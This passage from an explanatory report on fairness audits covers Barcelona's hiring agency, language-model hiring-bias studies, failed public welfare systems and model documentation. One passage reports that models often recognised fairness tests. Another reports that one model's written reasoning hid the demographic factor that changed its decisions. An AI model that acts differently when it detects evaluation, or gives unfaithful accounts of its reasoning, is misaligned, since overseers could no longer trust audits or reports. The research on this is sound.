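6. The analyst reviews the profiles and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides whom to hire.

Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Shortlisting rates were much less equal.

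| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Salary below €15,000** | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| **€15,000 to €24,000** | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| **Above €24,000** | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| **Part-time** | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| **Full-time** | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Auditors often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The threshold comes from 1978 US guidelines and has no legal force in Spain.

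An overall figure can hide such differences if women and men are candidates for different jobs. Suppose that 80 percent of women's records and 20 percent of men's were for part-time jobs. At the rates in the table, analysts would shortlist 11.5 percent of women and 11.8 percent of men, a ratio of 0.97, even though they would shortlist women for full-time jobs at a much lower rate than men.

The hiring figures also leave out the shortlist, where women did worse overall, so differences at one stage may have offset those at another. Even the parity in hiring is uncertain, because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions.

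Other comparisons also showed women at a disadvantage. The vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary €1,147 lower than those matched to men, and women were behind in 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0 percent of matched candidates but 14.6 percent of shortlisted candidates. Among people aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4 percent of women and 13.3 percent of men. Candidates with degrees were shortlisted less often than those who had only finished secondary school, which affected women more because more of them had degrees.

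The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the rates fell from about 18 to 9 percent. If both groups' rates had halved, the gap would have been about 3.3 points, so women's chances improved relative to men's. Galdón-Clavell cannot tell whether the agency became fairer or the mix of candidates and vacancies changed. Either way, audits in 2017 and 2022 would have produced very different results.

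The records contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force. Older people may not have registered, or searches and employers' requirements may have excluded them. The data may also have been cut off at that age before the audit. This last explanation seems quite likely, because discrimination would usually leave at least a few exceptions among half a million records.

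#### What the vendor withheld

TalentClue did not give the agency or the auditor its matching and ranking rules, the weight it put on each signal, or the results of any fairness tests it had run. Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The agency also kept no record of keywords, the people searches left out, or the reasons for shortlisting someone, so the vendor's secrecy accounts for only some of the gaps in the audit.

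#### How far to trust the results

The audit had no data on qualifications, skills or experience. If men had more relevant experience, part of the gap might be justified, and if women had more, the true disparity was larger.

Some groups were very small, including non-binary candidates, who had only 285 records. Their shortlisting rate was 3.5 percent, or about 10 shortlistings, compared with 11.9 percent for men. The rate was 5.8 percent for EU foreigners and 6.5 percent for non-EU foreigners, compared with 10.3 percent for Spaniards. Language skills might account for some of this difference, and 14.5 percent of records did not list a country of origin.

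A few of the published counts are inconsistent. The paper reports that 24 percent of records lack gender, but also that there are more than 240,000 records each for men and women, which would leave at most about 3 percent without it. It also reports that 0.077 percent of the 242 non-EU candidates were forwarded to employers, which is less than one person. The main shortlisting results may still be right, but the agency should recount them before acting on the exact ratios.

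The sole author works for Eticas, the firm whose method the audit used. The paper recommends continuous monitoring with support from independent evaluation providers, a recommendation from which such a firm could benefit. This does not discredit the figures, which came from the agency's own records, but it is another reason for someone else to check them.

### Language models that screen job applicants

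Economists have long tested employers by sending them matched applications under different names. In an experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names. Researchers can run the same test on language models at a much larger scale, and these audits have found bias both for and against applicants with distinctively Black names.

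Newer language models have shown different hiring biases from an older one. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the applicant's name, and asked whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a difference of 2.1 percent of all pairs. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most of the newer models favoured women.

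Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' alignment efforts first overcorrected the bias and later brought models closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but the audit included only one model from 2023 and did not test the effect of training. Size or other differences between models may also matter. The small Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B had almost none.

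The information around the CV can matter just as much. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told every model not to discriminate, and in a bare test the gaps between demographic groups were close to zero. Adding realistic details, such as a company description from its careers page, produced gaps of up to 12 points, always in favour of Black and female applicants. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Asking leading models to reason before answering closed the gap, but the gap returned when the instructions said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

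The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the applicant's race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

Audits also differ in whether they ask a model to rate people one at a time or rank them side by side. In an earlier study of charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating but penalised some of them when ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using five models and 40,726 requests. They did not find it, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests.

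They also planted disparities of known size to test their method. It measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less. For hiring, a larger sample ruled out a ranking penalty against Black applicants as large as the largest one in the charity study. The lending and triage data could not rule out a penalty that large.

| | Karvonen and Marks | Gao and colleagues | Vohra and Ravikiran |
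|---|---|---|---|
| **Applications** | Real CVs, with details about the employer | Invented profiles for about 6,000 real job adverts | 12 invented profiles for each type of decision |
| **Question** | Interview or not | Phone interview or not | Rating, yes or no, and ranking of four applicants |
| **Models** | Leading and open models of 2024 and 2025 | 14 models from 2023 to 2026 | Five recent models |
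| **Racial gap** | Up to 12 points in favour of Black applicants | From 2.1 points for white names to 3.0 for Black names | None significant |

The two audits from 2026 disagree less than they seem to. Both included the model Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.0 point in the audit by Gao and colleagues. Vohra and Ravikiran pooled their five models, so a gap in one could disappear in the average. The two audits also used different profiles and instructions.

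Models can often detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented four copies of an application that differed only in name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models ranked them equally every time and usually identified the request as a fairness or bias test. Such a test does not show how a model ranks applicants who really differ. The researchers therefore hid the racial comparison among applications of varying quality, and the models then identified it as a fairness test, without being asked, only 2 percent of the time. In these rankings, being listed first helped an applicant by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any racial difference.

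A flaw in an audit's design can make a system look biased when it is not. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, rewording the instructions appeared to bias the models against Black applicants. But the Black and white names had been attached to different applications, and the effect almost vanished when the researchers compared comparable applications.

Job adverts may also affect the direction of bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an audit of 22 models and 70 professions in which nearly all the models preferred women, but suggests that this result may depend on the task and on gendered wording in the advert. Individual applicants could lose out even when the average gap between groups is zero. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that models summarised the same CV differently depending on the name attached, without consistently favouring any group.

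The evidence no longer supports a general expectation that language models will copy employers' preference for white men. But none of these audits followed real applicants through an employer's hiring process, and small changes to the setup had large effects. An employer would need to test its chosen model with its own instructions, adverts and typical CVs.

Access to a model's internals also makes some repairs possible. Karvonen and Marks identified patterns of internal activity that corresponded to race and gender in four open models, and moved them to a neutral midpoint while the models assessed applicants. This reduced every gap between groups to below 2.5 points and most to below 1, while scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method also worked when the only hint of an applicant's race was the college listed on their CV. An employer that rents a closed model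 cannot make this change itself.

### What audits cannot do

Outcomes alone cannot establish what caused a disparity. In Barcelona, women's lower shortlisting rates could have come from differences between candidates, from TalentClue's ranking or from the analysts' choices. The agency could separate the ranking's effect from the analysts' by running matched test profiles through the software, then giving analysts matched lists to review.

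Auditors also cannot measure how a system treats people who never enter its data. Comparing Barcelona's records with the labour force showed that older people were missing, but the reason could not be determined from the records. All the patients in the health study had insurance, so its findings do not cover sick people without insurance. Testing a system with invented applicants does not solve this problem, because auditors still cannot tell who was discouraged from applying.

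An auditor also cannot compel a remedy. The health algorithm's manufacturer chose to cooperate, and the face-analysis companies responded after bad publicity, but British police forces put other priorities ahead of a remedy. They use face-matching software to compare images of suspects with more than 19 million custody photos, and the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*, the test found false positive rates in some circumstances of 0.04 percent for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. The rate was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men.

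Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias was discovered more than a year before the government admitted it. Police forces had successfully argued against a measure to reduce it, complaining that the measure gave them fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. But its deputy commissioner said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had learned of the bias only the week before.

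## Case histories of public systems that failed

A case history covers what officials do after they receive an audit's figures, which the audit itself rarely does. It can also show what they planned and who warned them. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, describes how Amsterdam followed the usual advice on responsible AI when developing its welfare model, Smart Check. The city hired consultants, tested for bias, chose an explainable model and consulted benefit recipients.

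### Amsterdam's plan and the objections to it

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a welfare model, in 2019. More than half of the city's investigations of welfare applications had found no wrongdoing, and officials wanted to trouble fewer innocent people. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents from facing debt collection.

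The city trained its explainable boosting machine on 3,400 past investigations. One of the 15 inputs was the number of addresses an applicant had registered. The designers left out postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

The Participation Council did not. This body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates advised the city on welfare, and in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam lists three objections:

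- An early version used year of birth, which the council considered discriminatory.
- The city would process a great deal of personal data to find a small number of irregularities. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 percent, so the city would be screening 97 honest applicants for every 3 dishonest ones.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

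The city removed age and some other inputs and continued the project. This dealt with the first objection, but changing the inputs could not settle whether the screening was proportionate or who should decide. The elected city council heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

### The first results and the correction

Amsterdam officials chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency rather than the burden on vulnerable groups.

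The data team ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. This version flagged 53 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 percent of Dutch ones. By the city's own measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14 percent more likely than women.

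The city also checked its caseworkers' decisions for bias, which agencies seldom do before they introduce a model. It found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by whether applicants' nationality was Western or non-Western. The corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often, and in internal tests it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

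The correction covered only nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents, who already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, were at an even greater disadvantage afterwards. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model might treat migrant women unfairly even if it treated migrants as a whole fairly. The results the city gave the journalists could not show whether it did, because they covered one attribute at a time.

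### The pilot

In 2023 the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the model mostly led to more, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely than before to merit one. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

The city gives a more favourable account on its project page, reporting that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The performance claim is hard to check because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no applications screened by caseworkers in the same months to compare.

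The city may have been right that the evidence of bias was inconclusive. Suppose the model scored 800 men and 800 women, and wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men and 18.3 percent of the women, a rate 22 percent higher for women. The difference of 3.3 percentage points is slightly smaller than its 3.6-point margin of error. If both rates were twice as high, the same ratio would be strong evidence of a real difference. Either way, the city could not show that the model was free of bias.

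#### Too many positive cases in training

The model probably flagged so many people because of its training data. More than half of its training records were positive, compared with the 7 percent or so that caseworkers ordinarily flagged, so the model overestimated how common problems were and gave ordinary applicants scores that were too high.

Suppose half the training records are positive, 7 percent of ordinary applications merit investigation, and the two sets of people are otherwise alike. The odds of a positive case are then 1 to 1 in training and 7 to 93 in practice. An applicant who scores 0.56, the city's threshold, has odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27, according to the model. Multiplying by 7/93 gives odds of 0.096, a probability of about 9 percent. To flag only people with a real probability of 56 percent or more, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

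The first round of testing probably hid this problem. In the test group, 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of Dutch ones were positive cases, which suggests that the group also contained far more positive cases than ordinary applications do. Fully investigating a random sample of all applications would have been a better test, though it would have meant investigating many people whom nobody suspected.

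A higher threshold would have produced fewer wrong flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. One possibility is that the weights, which balanced the groups among people the city had already investigated, overcorrected among applicants in general.

#### The decision to stop

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The city council agreed to the decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

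Bias continued after Amsterdam stopped using Smart Check, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, treated women and Dutch nationals worse. The city repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias and abolished the Participation Council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes the claims that it was fairer and more accurate than staff.

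### Does reducing one bias always increase another?

Lighthouse Reports concluded from the Amsterdam case that whenever base rates differ, narrowing the gap in false positive rates will "invariably" widen the gap in false discovery rates, selection rates or both. The impossibility theorems prove only that some gaps must remain, which does not rule out all of them shrinking.

The two groups of 100 from the proofs provide a counterexample. In these groups, 50 people in group A and 20 in group B have the outcome. Suppose the agency replaces its rule with a more accurate one.

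| | Old rule: A | Old rule: B | New rule: A | New rule: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged correctly** | 40 | 12 | 40 | 16 |
| **Flagged wrongly** | 15 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| **Selection rate** | 55% | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| **True positive rate** | 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| **False positive rate** | 30% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| **False discovery rate** | 27% | 40% | 11% | 20% |

The gap in false positive rates falls from 20 percentage points to 5, the gap in false discovery rates from 13 to 9, and the gap in selection rates from 35 to 25.

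The journalists' statement is closer to the truth when a correction leaves accuracy unchanged. Elzayn and Goldin's accounting identity implies that reducing one kind of unfairness then increases another, at least by their measures.

Amsterdam's chosen measure, the share of a group that is wrongly flagged, is easier to reconcile with other fairness measures than the false positive rate is. It equals the group's selection rate multiplied by its false discovery rate, so a rule can equalise all three across groups. For example, a rule could flag 20 people in each group of 100, 4 of them wrongly. If 50 people in group A and 20 in group B had the outcome, the rule would find 16 of them in each group, so someone with the outcome would be far more likely to be missed in group A. The gap in false discovery rates widened when Amsterdam reweighed its data, but this resulted from one correction to one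 model. No theorem made it inevitable or required parents to lose when migrants gained.

### Rotterdam's weak model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank all its benefit recipients by risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Lighthouse Reports obtained the city's own evaluation, which found the model only 50 percent better at finding fraud than picking people at random. If 100 random checks turned up 20 breaches, 100 chosen by the model would turn up about 30. One expert who examined the results for the journalists called this "essentially random guessing."

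The inputs to Rotterdam's model included caseworkers' comments on people's appearance and several measures of how well people spoke Dutch. Rotterdam's Court of Audit had warned that using fluency in Dutch could lead to discrimination. The journalists showed that such inputs raised people's scores, but they had no data on how often the model was right about each group. Even without that data, the city had reason to doubt the model, because its predictions were weak and a home visit is a serious intrusion.

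### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Over six years, the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center, and most were migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The administration used a machine learning model as one way of choosing which parents to investigate. Its inputs included income and whether the parent was a Dutch national, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority criticised the use of these inputs. Lighthouse Reports has called the model's role in the scandal unclear in one article and leading in another. The model could determine which parents came under suspicion, but their treatment after that resulted from other faults.

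The worst of these was a rule that let the administration reclaim the whole childcare benefit from any parent who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €300 might have to repay all of it. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law.

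The burden of proof fell on the parents. Officials often stopped payments first and then asked for evidence, without making clear which document was missing. Appeals rarely helped, because the highest administrative court upheld the strict rule until October 2019. The administration had received clear warnings in 2017, when the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families and one of the administration's own lawyers advised that parents in the same case should receive compensation.

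If the administration had chosen the same number of parents by lottery, fewer of them would have been migrants. But just as many families would have faced the same rule and had the same small chance of winning an appeal.

After the inquiry, the government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. For 35,000 parents, that comes to more than €1 billion before any payments for further losses.

### Robodebt

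From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a simple calculation, without machine learning, to decide that welfare recipients had been overpaid. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging".

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, so the scheme spread each person's income evenly across the fortnights. Suppose someone has no work for 13 fortnights, claims benefits and truthfully reports earning nothing, then works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation implies that they concealed A$13,000 while on benefits. If each extra dollar of earnings reduces the benefit by 50 cents, the government demands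 A$6,500 that the person does not owe.

The income averaging used by Australia's Robodebt scheme would be correct for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits move in and out of work. It also gave no legal basis for a debt. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a Royal Commission later investigated how it had come about. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

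As in the Netherlands, people had to prove their innocence. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) describes letters that pointed out a difference between two income figures and asked or required recipients to confirm or correct their income. Someone who could not find payslips from years earlier might face a debt collector or lose a tax refund. Some people won at a tribunal, but those decisions did not bind the government in other cases. The department did not appeal them, so for years no court ruled on the method.

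Officials had also been told there was a problem. In *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, Schneider reads the inquiry as showing that people knew from the beginning that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it for almost three more years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015, and the other had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation of the scheme. The commission referred neither for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence.

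#### What the victims received

Estimates of the harm depend on what is counted. Mortgage Business reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each.

In 2020 the government agreed to repay this money and cancel the remaining debts. The first class action produced about A$112 million in further payments, distributed in 2022. The victims' lawyers had settled without seeing important evidence that the Royal Commission later obtained, so they challenged the settlement. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

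SBS reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share. After the litigation funder's proposed commission and payments to the lead claimants, about A$403.6 million would remain, an average of roughly A$3,200 per person. Under the proposed terms, people who had repaid some of an invalid debt could take a fixed payment of between A$750 and A$1,750. Others could ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for personal injury, including psychiatric illness. Relatives could also claim if a debt had contributed to someone's death. The administrators expected to finish the fixed payments by March 2027 and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

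The affair has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, by AAP's count, which is more than the debts it tried to collect.

### Which failures the technical methods could have caught

Technical checks could have revealed several of these failures early, but they would have been little use against the rules themselves.

| Failure | Fairness test | Explanation of a decision | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
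| **Amsterdam: more wrong flags for women in the pilot** | Yes, and it did | No | Yes |
| **Amsterdam: threshold too low** | No | No | Yes, on a random sample of applications |
| **Rotterdam: predictions barely better than chance** | No | No | Yes, and the city's own evaluation did |
| **Childcare benefits: nationality used to select parents** | Probably | Yes, if it listed the inputs | Yes |
| **Childcare benefits: full repayment for a small shortfall** | No | It would only have stated the rule | Only if the auditor questioned the law |
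| **Robodebt: averaged income** | Not reliably | Yes, if it showed the calculation | Yes, by checking debts against payslips |
| **Robodebt: officials who misled others** | No | No | Only with independent access to documents |

A fairness test compares groups, so it can miss a harm that affects all of them. If Robodebt had raised false debts against men and women equally often, it would have passed a test for sex bias. To reveal the flaw, a test would have had to compare people with steady earnings and people with irregular earnings, and anyone who thought of that comparison would already have understood the flaw. A system can also be unlawful regardless of its error rates. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to respect for private life.

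Robodebt also shows that an interpretable method can have limited value. Anyone who knew about the averaging could see what was wrong with it, and several people did. A letter that set out the calculation would have helped recipients object, but they would still have needed old payslips and an official willing to listen.

An auditor could have found the error by recalculating a few hundred debts from fortnightly earnings. The Ombudsman investigated the scheme, but one official misled the investigators. An audit that relies on the agency's answers is weak evidence when the agency has something to hide.

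A more recent Dutch case suggests that even a clear measurement may not lead to action. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes press reports that an internal analysis at the benefits agency UWV had found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had the analysis from December 2025, but the minister called for an investigation only when the press reported it the following October.

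### The missing successes

These cases cannot show how often public systems fail. Suppose 10 of 100 systems fail badly and 90 work well, and journalists report 8 of the failures and 1 of the successes. Eight of the nine published histories would then be about failures, although nine in ten systems worked. The published cases also do not represent all failures. Lighthouse Reports asked dozens of public bodies for material like Rotterdam's, and only Rotterdam provided all of it. Amsterdam was also unusually open, so the best-documented failures come partly from the agencies most willing to be inspected.

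Warnings can also look clearer in hindsight. The Participation Council feared discrimination, and the pilot seemed to prove it right. But most public projects draw objections, and people rarely write case histories about warnings that turned out to be wrong. To learn how reliable such warnings are, researchers would have to record objections to a group of projects before they started, then follow all of them.

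Independent evaluations could correct for this selection, but Galdón-Clavell found comparatively few of public systems in use. Some of the systems more likely to succeed look for people to help instead of people to investigate. De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam search for residents who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. In July 2025 the city started using a tool that picks out requests that qualify for a local tax reduction, and an employee makes the final decision. The city's entry for the tool, Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, describes it as faster and easier for everyone, but that is much weaker evidence than an outside evaluation, and Smart Check's entry made similar promises.

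The Dutch benefits administration has used another such algorithm since 2022. It identifies parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that staff can offer them a personal adviser before the debt builds up. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 parents had accepted the offer by June 2024, and that the algorithm had identified most of them.

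The Netherlands Court of Audit found serious flaws in May 2025. Colleagues who looked for fraud could also read advisers' notes of conversations with parents, so a parent who asked for help might provide evidence for an investigation. In December 2026 the administration was still using the algorithm and had not entered it in the public register.

The 1,800 acceptances show that many parents wanted help, but not that the help reduced their debts. If the administration has more eligible parents than advisers, it could offer the places by lottery and compare the two groups' debts a year later. The Utah court trial used a similar comparison and found that judges who saw risk scores released more people. It remains better evidence of a public system doing some good than any of these case histories.

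## Studies of practitioners, documentation and ethics training

In several of the case histories, people inside the organisation knew about a fault, or could easily have found it, long before the public did. Rotterdam had a script for comparing groups but never used it, and some Australian officials apparently knew from the start that Robodebt conflicted with social security law. Researchers have designed documents that require a system's builders to answer set questions, so that such knowledge comes out earlier. Universities and professional bodies also try to teach them ethics. There is much more evidence about how often developers fill in the documents than about whether documents or teaching change anyone's decisions.

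### Datasheets, model cards, internal audits and impact assessments

| Document | What it records | Who writes it | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Datasheet** | Where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it is suitable for | The people who created the dataset | People deciding whether to use it |
| **Model card** | A model's intended uses and its performance for different groups | The organisation releasing the model | Developers, buyers, policymakers and people affected |
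| **Internal audit report** | Risks, test results and planned repairs, judged against the company's own principles | A team of employees, using the product team's records | The company's leaders and the product team |
| **Impact assessment** | Whom a system may affect, how, and how severely | Internal auditors or the organisation planning the system | Managers and auditors, and sometimes the public |

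Datasheets and model cards name whoever made the dataset or model, and an internal audit lists the people who contributed. But the proposals do not require a particular official to sign off on the decision to go ahead, so a reader may not learn who is accountable for the result.

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrow a practice from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its test results and recommended uses. Dataset creators would write a similar sheet by answering a list of questions, which they should read before collecting any data, when they can still change their plans. One question is whether the dataset is a sample of a larger set and, if so, whether it is representative. In Amsterdam, answering honestly would have meant reporting the excess of positive cases in the training records, which probably made the pilot flag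 too many people.

Another question covers missing values. *Responsible Data Management* gives the example of job applicants who leave their gender blank, where common software may fill each gap with the most frequent answer. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 50 of the men and 150 of the women leave the question blank. That leaves 450 recorded men and 350 recorded women, so the software marks all 200 blanks as men. The dataset now has 650 men and 350 women, and any later comparison of the sexes will count 150 women as men. An auditor might never suspect this without a written record of the step.

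A datasheet is the dataset creators' own account of what the dataset contains, and a reader has to trust it or check it. Gebru and colleagues state that it is not verification or proof.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a summary of one or two pages for each released model. The summary covers the intended uses, the uses the developers advise against, the test data, and the results for each group and for combinations of groups. The paper illustrates the need for combinations with a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women, because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But those women were white and the Black workers were men. A card that followed this advice in Amsterdam would have included the error rate for migrant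 women, which the city's published results left out.

The template leaves a lot to the company's discretion. It doesn't require anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques, and it allows for cases where details of the training data can't be provided. A company can therefore follow the template and still omit the information an outsider most needs.

Internal audits draw these documents together. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, divide an audit into five stages, all before launch:

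1. **Scoping.** The auditors review the system's purpose and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
2. **Mapping.** They list everyone involved, interview the staff and start a list of ways the system could fail.
3. **Collecting documents.** They check that the product team has produced the records it should have, including datasheets and model cards.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
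5. **Reflection.** They agree repairs with the engineers, or advise against launching, and file the whole record.

Raji and colleagues describe audits for two invented clients. One wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles, which could fail people with autism or people from cultures where they are expected not to smile in formal photographs. The fixes include using more varied training data and making the automatic trigger optional. The other client wants a model to screen reports of child abuse, where a false positive could break up a family and a false negative could leave a child in danger. This audit might lead to the project being cancelled.

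The case for internal audits rests on these illustrations and on comparisons with aviation, medicine and finance, where companies keep detailed records and check their own work. Commercial aviation has about one accident per two million flights. But airlines and manufacturers also answer to outside regulators, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal audits are only one of the checks in such industries and that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit. The comparison therefore supports combining internal and outside audits, but is weak evidence for internal audits alone.

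Kroll, in *Data Science Data Governance*, suggests that an organisation could keep its impact assessment for its own leaders and auditors, or publish it to invite comments from customers and civil society groups. An unpublished assessment may still improve a design, but the people it describes cannot correct it.

### Why publishing source code is not enough

A simpler route to accountability might be to make organisations publish their code. Kroll argues that this is neither necessary for oversight nor sufficient.

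Disclosing source code is unnecessary because there are other ways to establish the relevant facts. For example, an auditor can submit matched CVs to a hiring tool without seeing its code. Disclosure is also insufficient, because much of a model's behaviour comes from its data and how people collected and cleaned them, and because code does little to help the public understand a system. Kroll adds that disclosure can help people game a system and that companies nearly always resist it.

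The Rotterdam case supports the second half of the argument, because journalists who had the city's code still needed the trained model. The first half applies less widely. Outside testing alone would not have traced the bias in the American health programme to its label. Researchers needed the label and the inputs to do that, though not necessarily the code.

Code also reveals more about a system that applies a fixed rule, such as Robodebt's income averaging, than about a trained model. Outsiders learned of the unused fairness script by examining Rotterdam's code. Publishing a trained model's code can help an auditor decide what to ask next, but it will not settle most questions about the model.

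### What developers leave blank

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, encourages them to attach a model card. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43 percent) had cards, and those models accounted for about 90 percent of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

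| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | 74% | 81% |
| **Limitations** | 17% | 39% |
| **Evaluation** | 15% | 47% |
| **Environmental impact** | 2% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built the model and left out how well it worked and where it might fail. Only 30 percent of the limitations sections, or about 5 percent of all model cards, discussed limits of the data. Evaluation sections tended to give one overall result, which can hide errors that affect a particular group.

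Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 matched a template that model-building software inserts automatically. The software gives readers a figure they would otherwise lack, but the developer may have given the section no thought. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted the questions to make people reconsider their choices.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports much fuller cards in a later sample of 100 from the same site. More than 90 percent covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, about 60 percent listed uses outside the model's scope, and about 20 percent covered interpretability. These figures do not show that practice improved, because a sample of 100 may over-represent well-documented models, and the two studies classified sections differently. In both studies, however, technical details were much more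 common than information about safe use.

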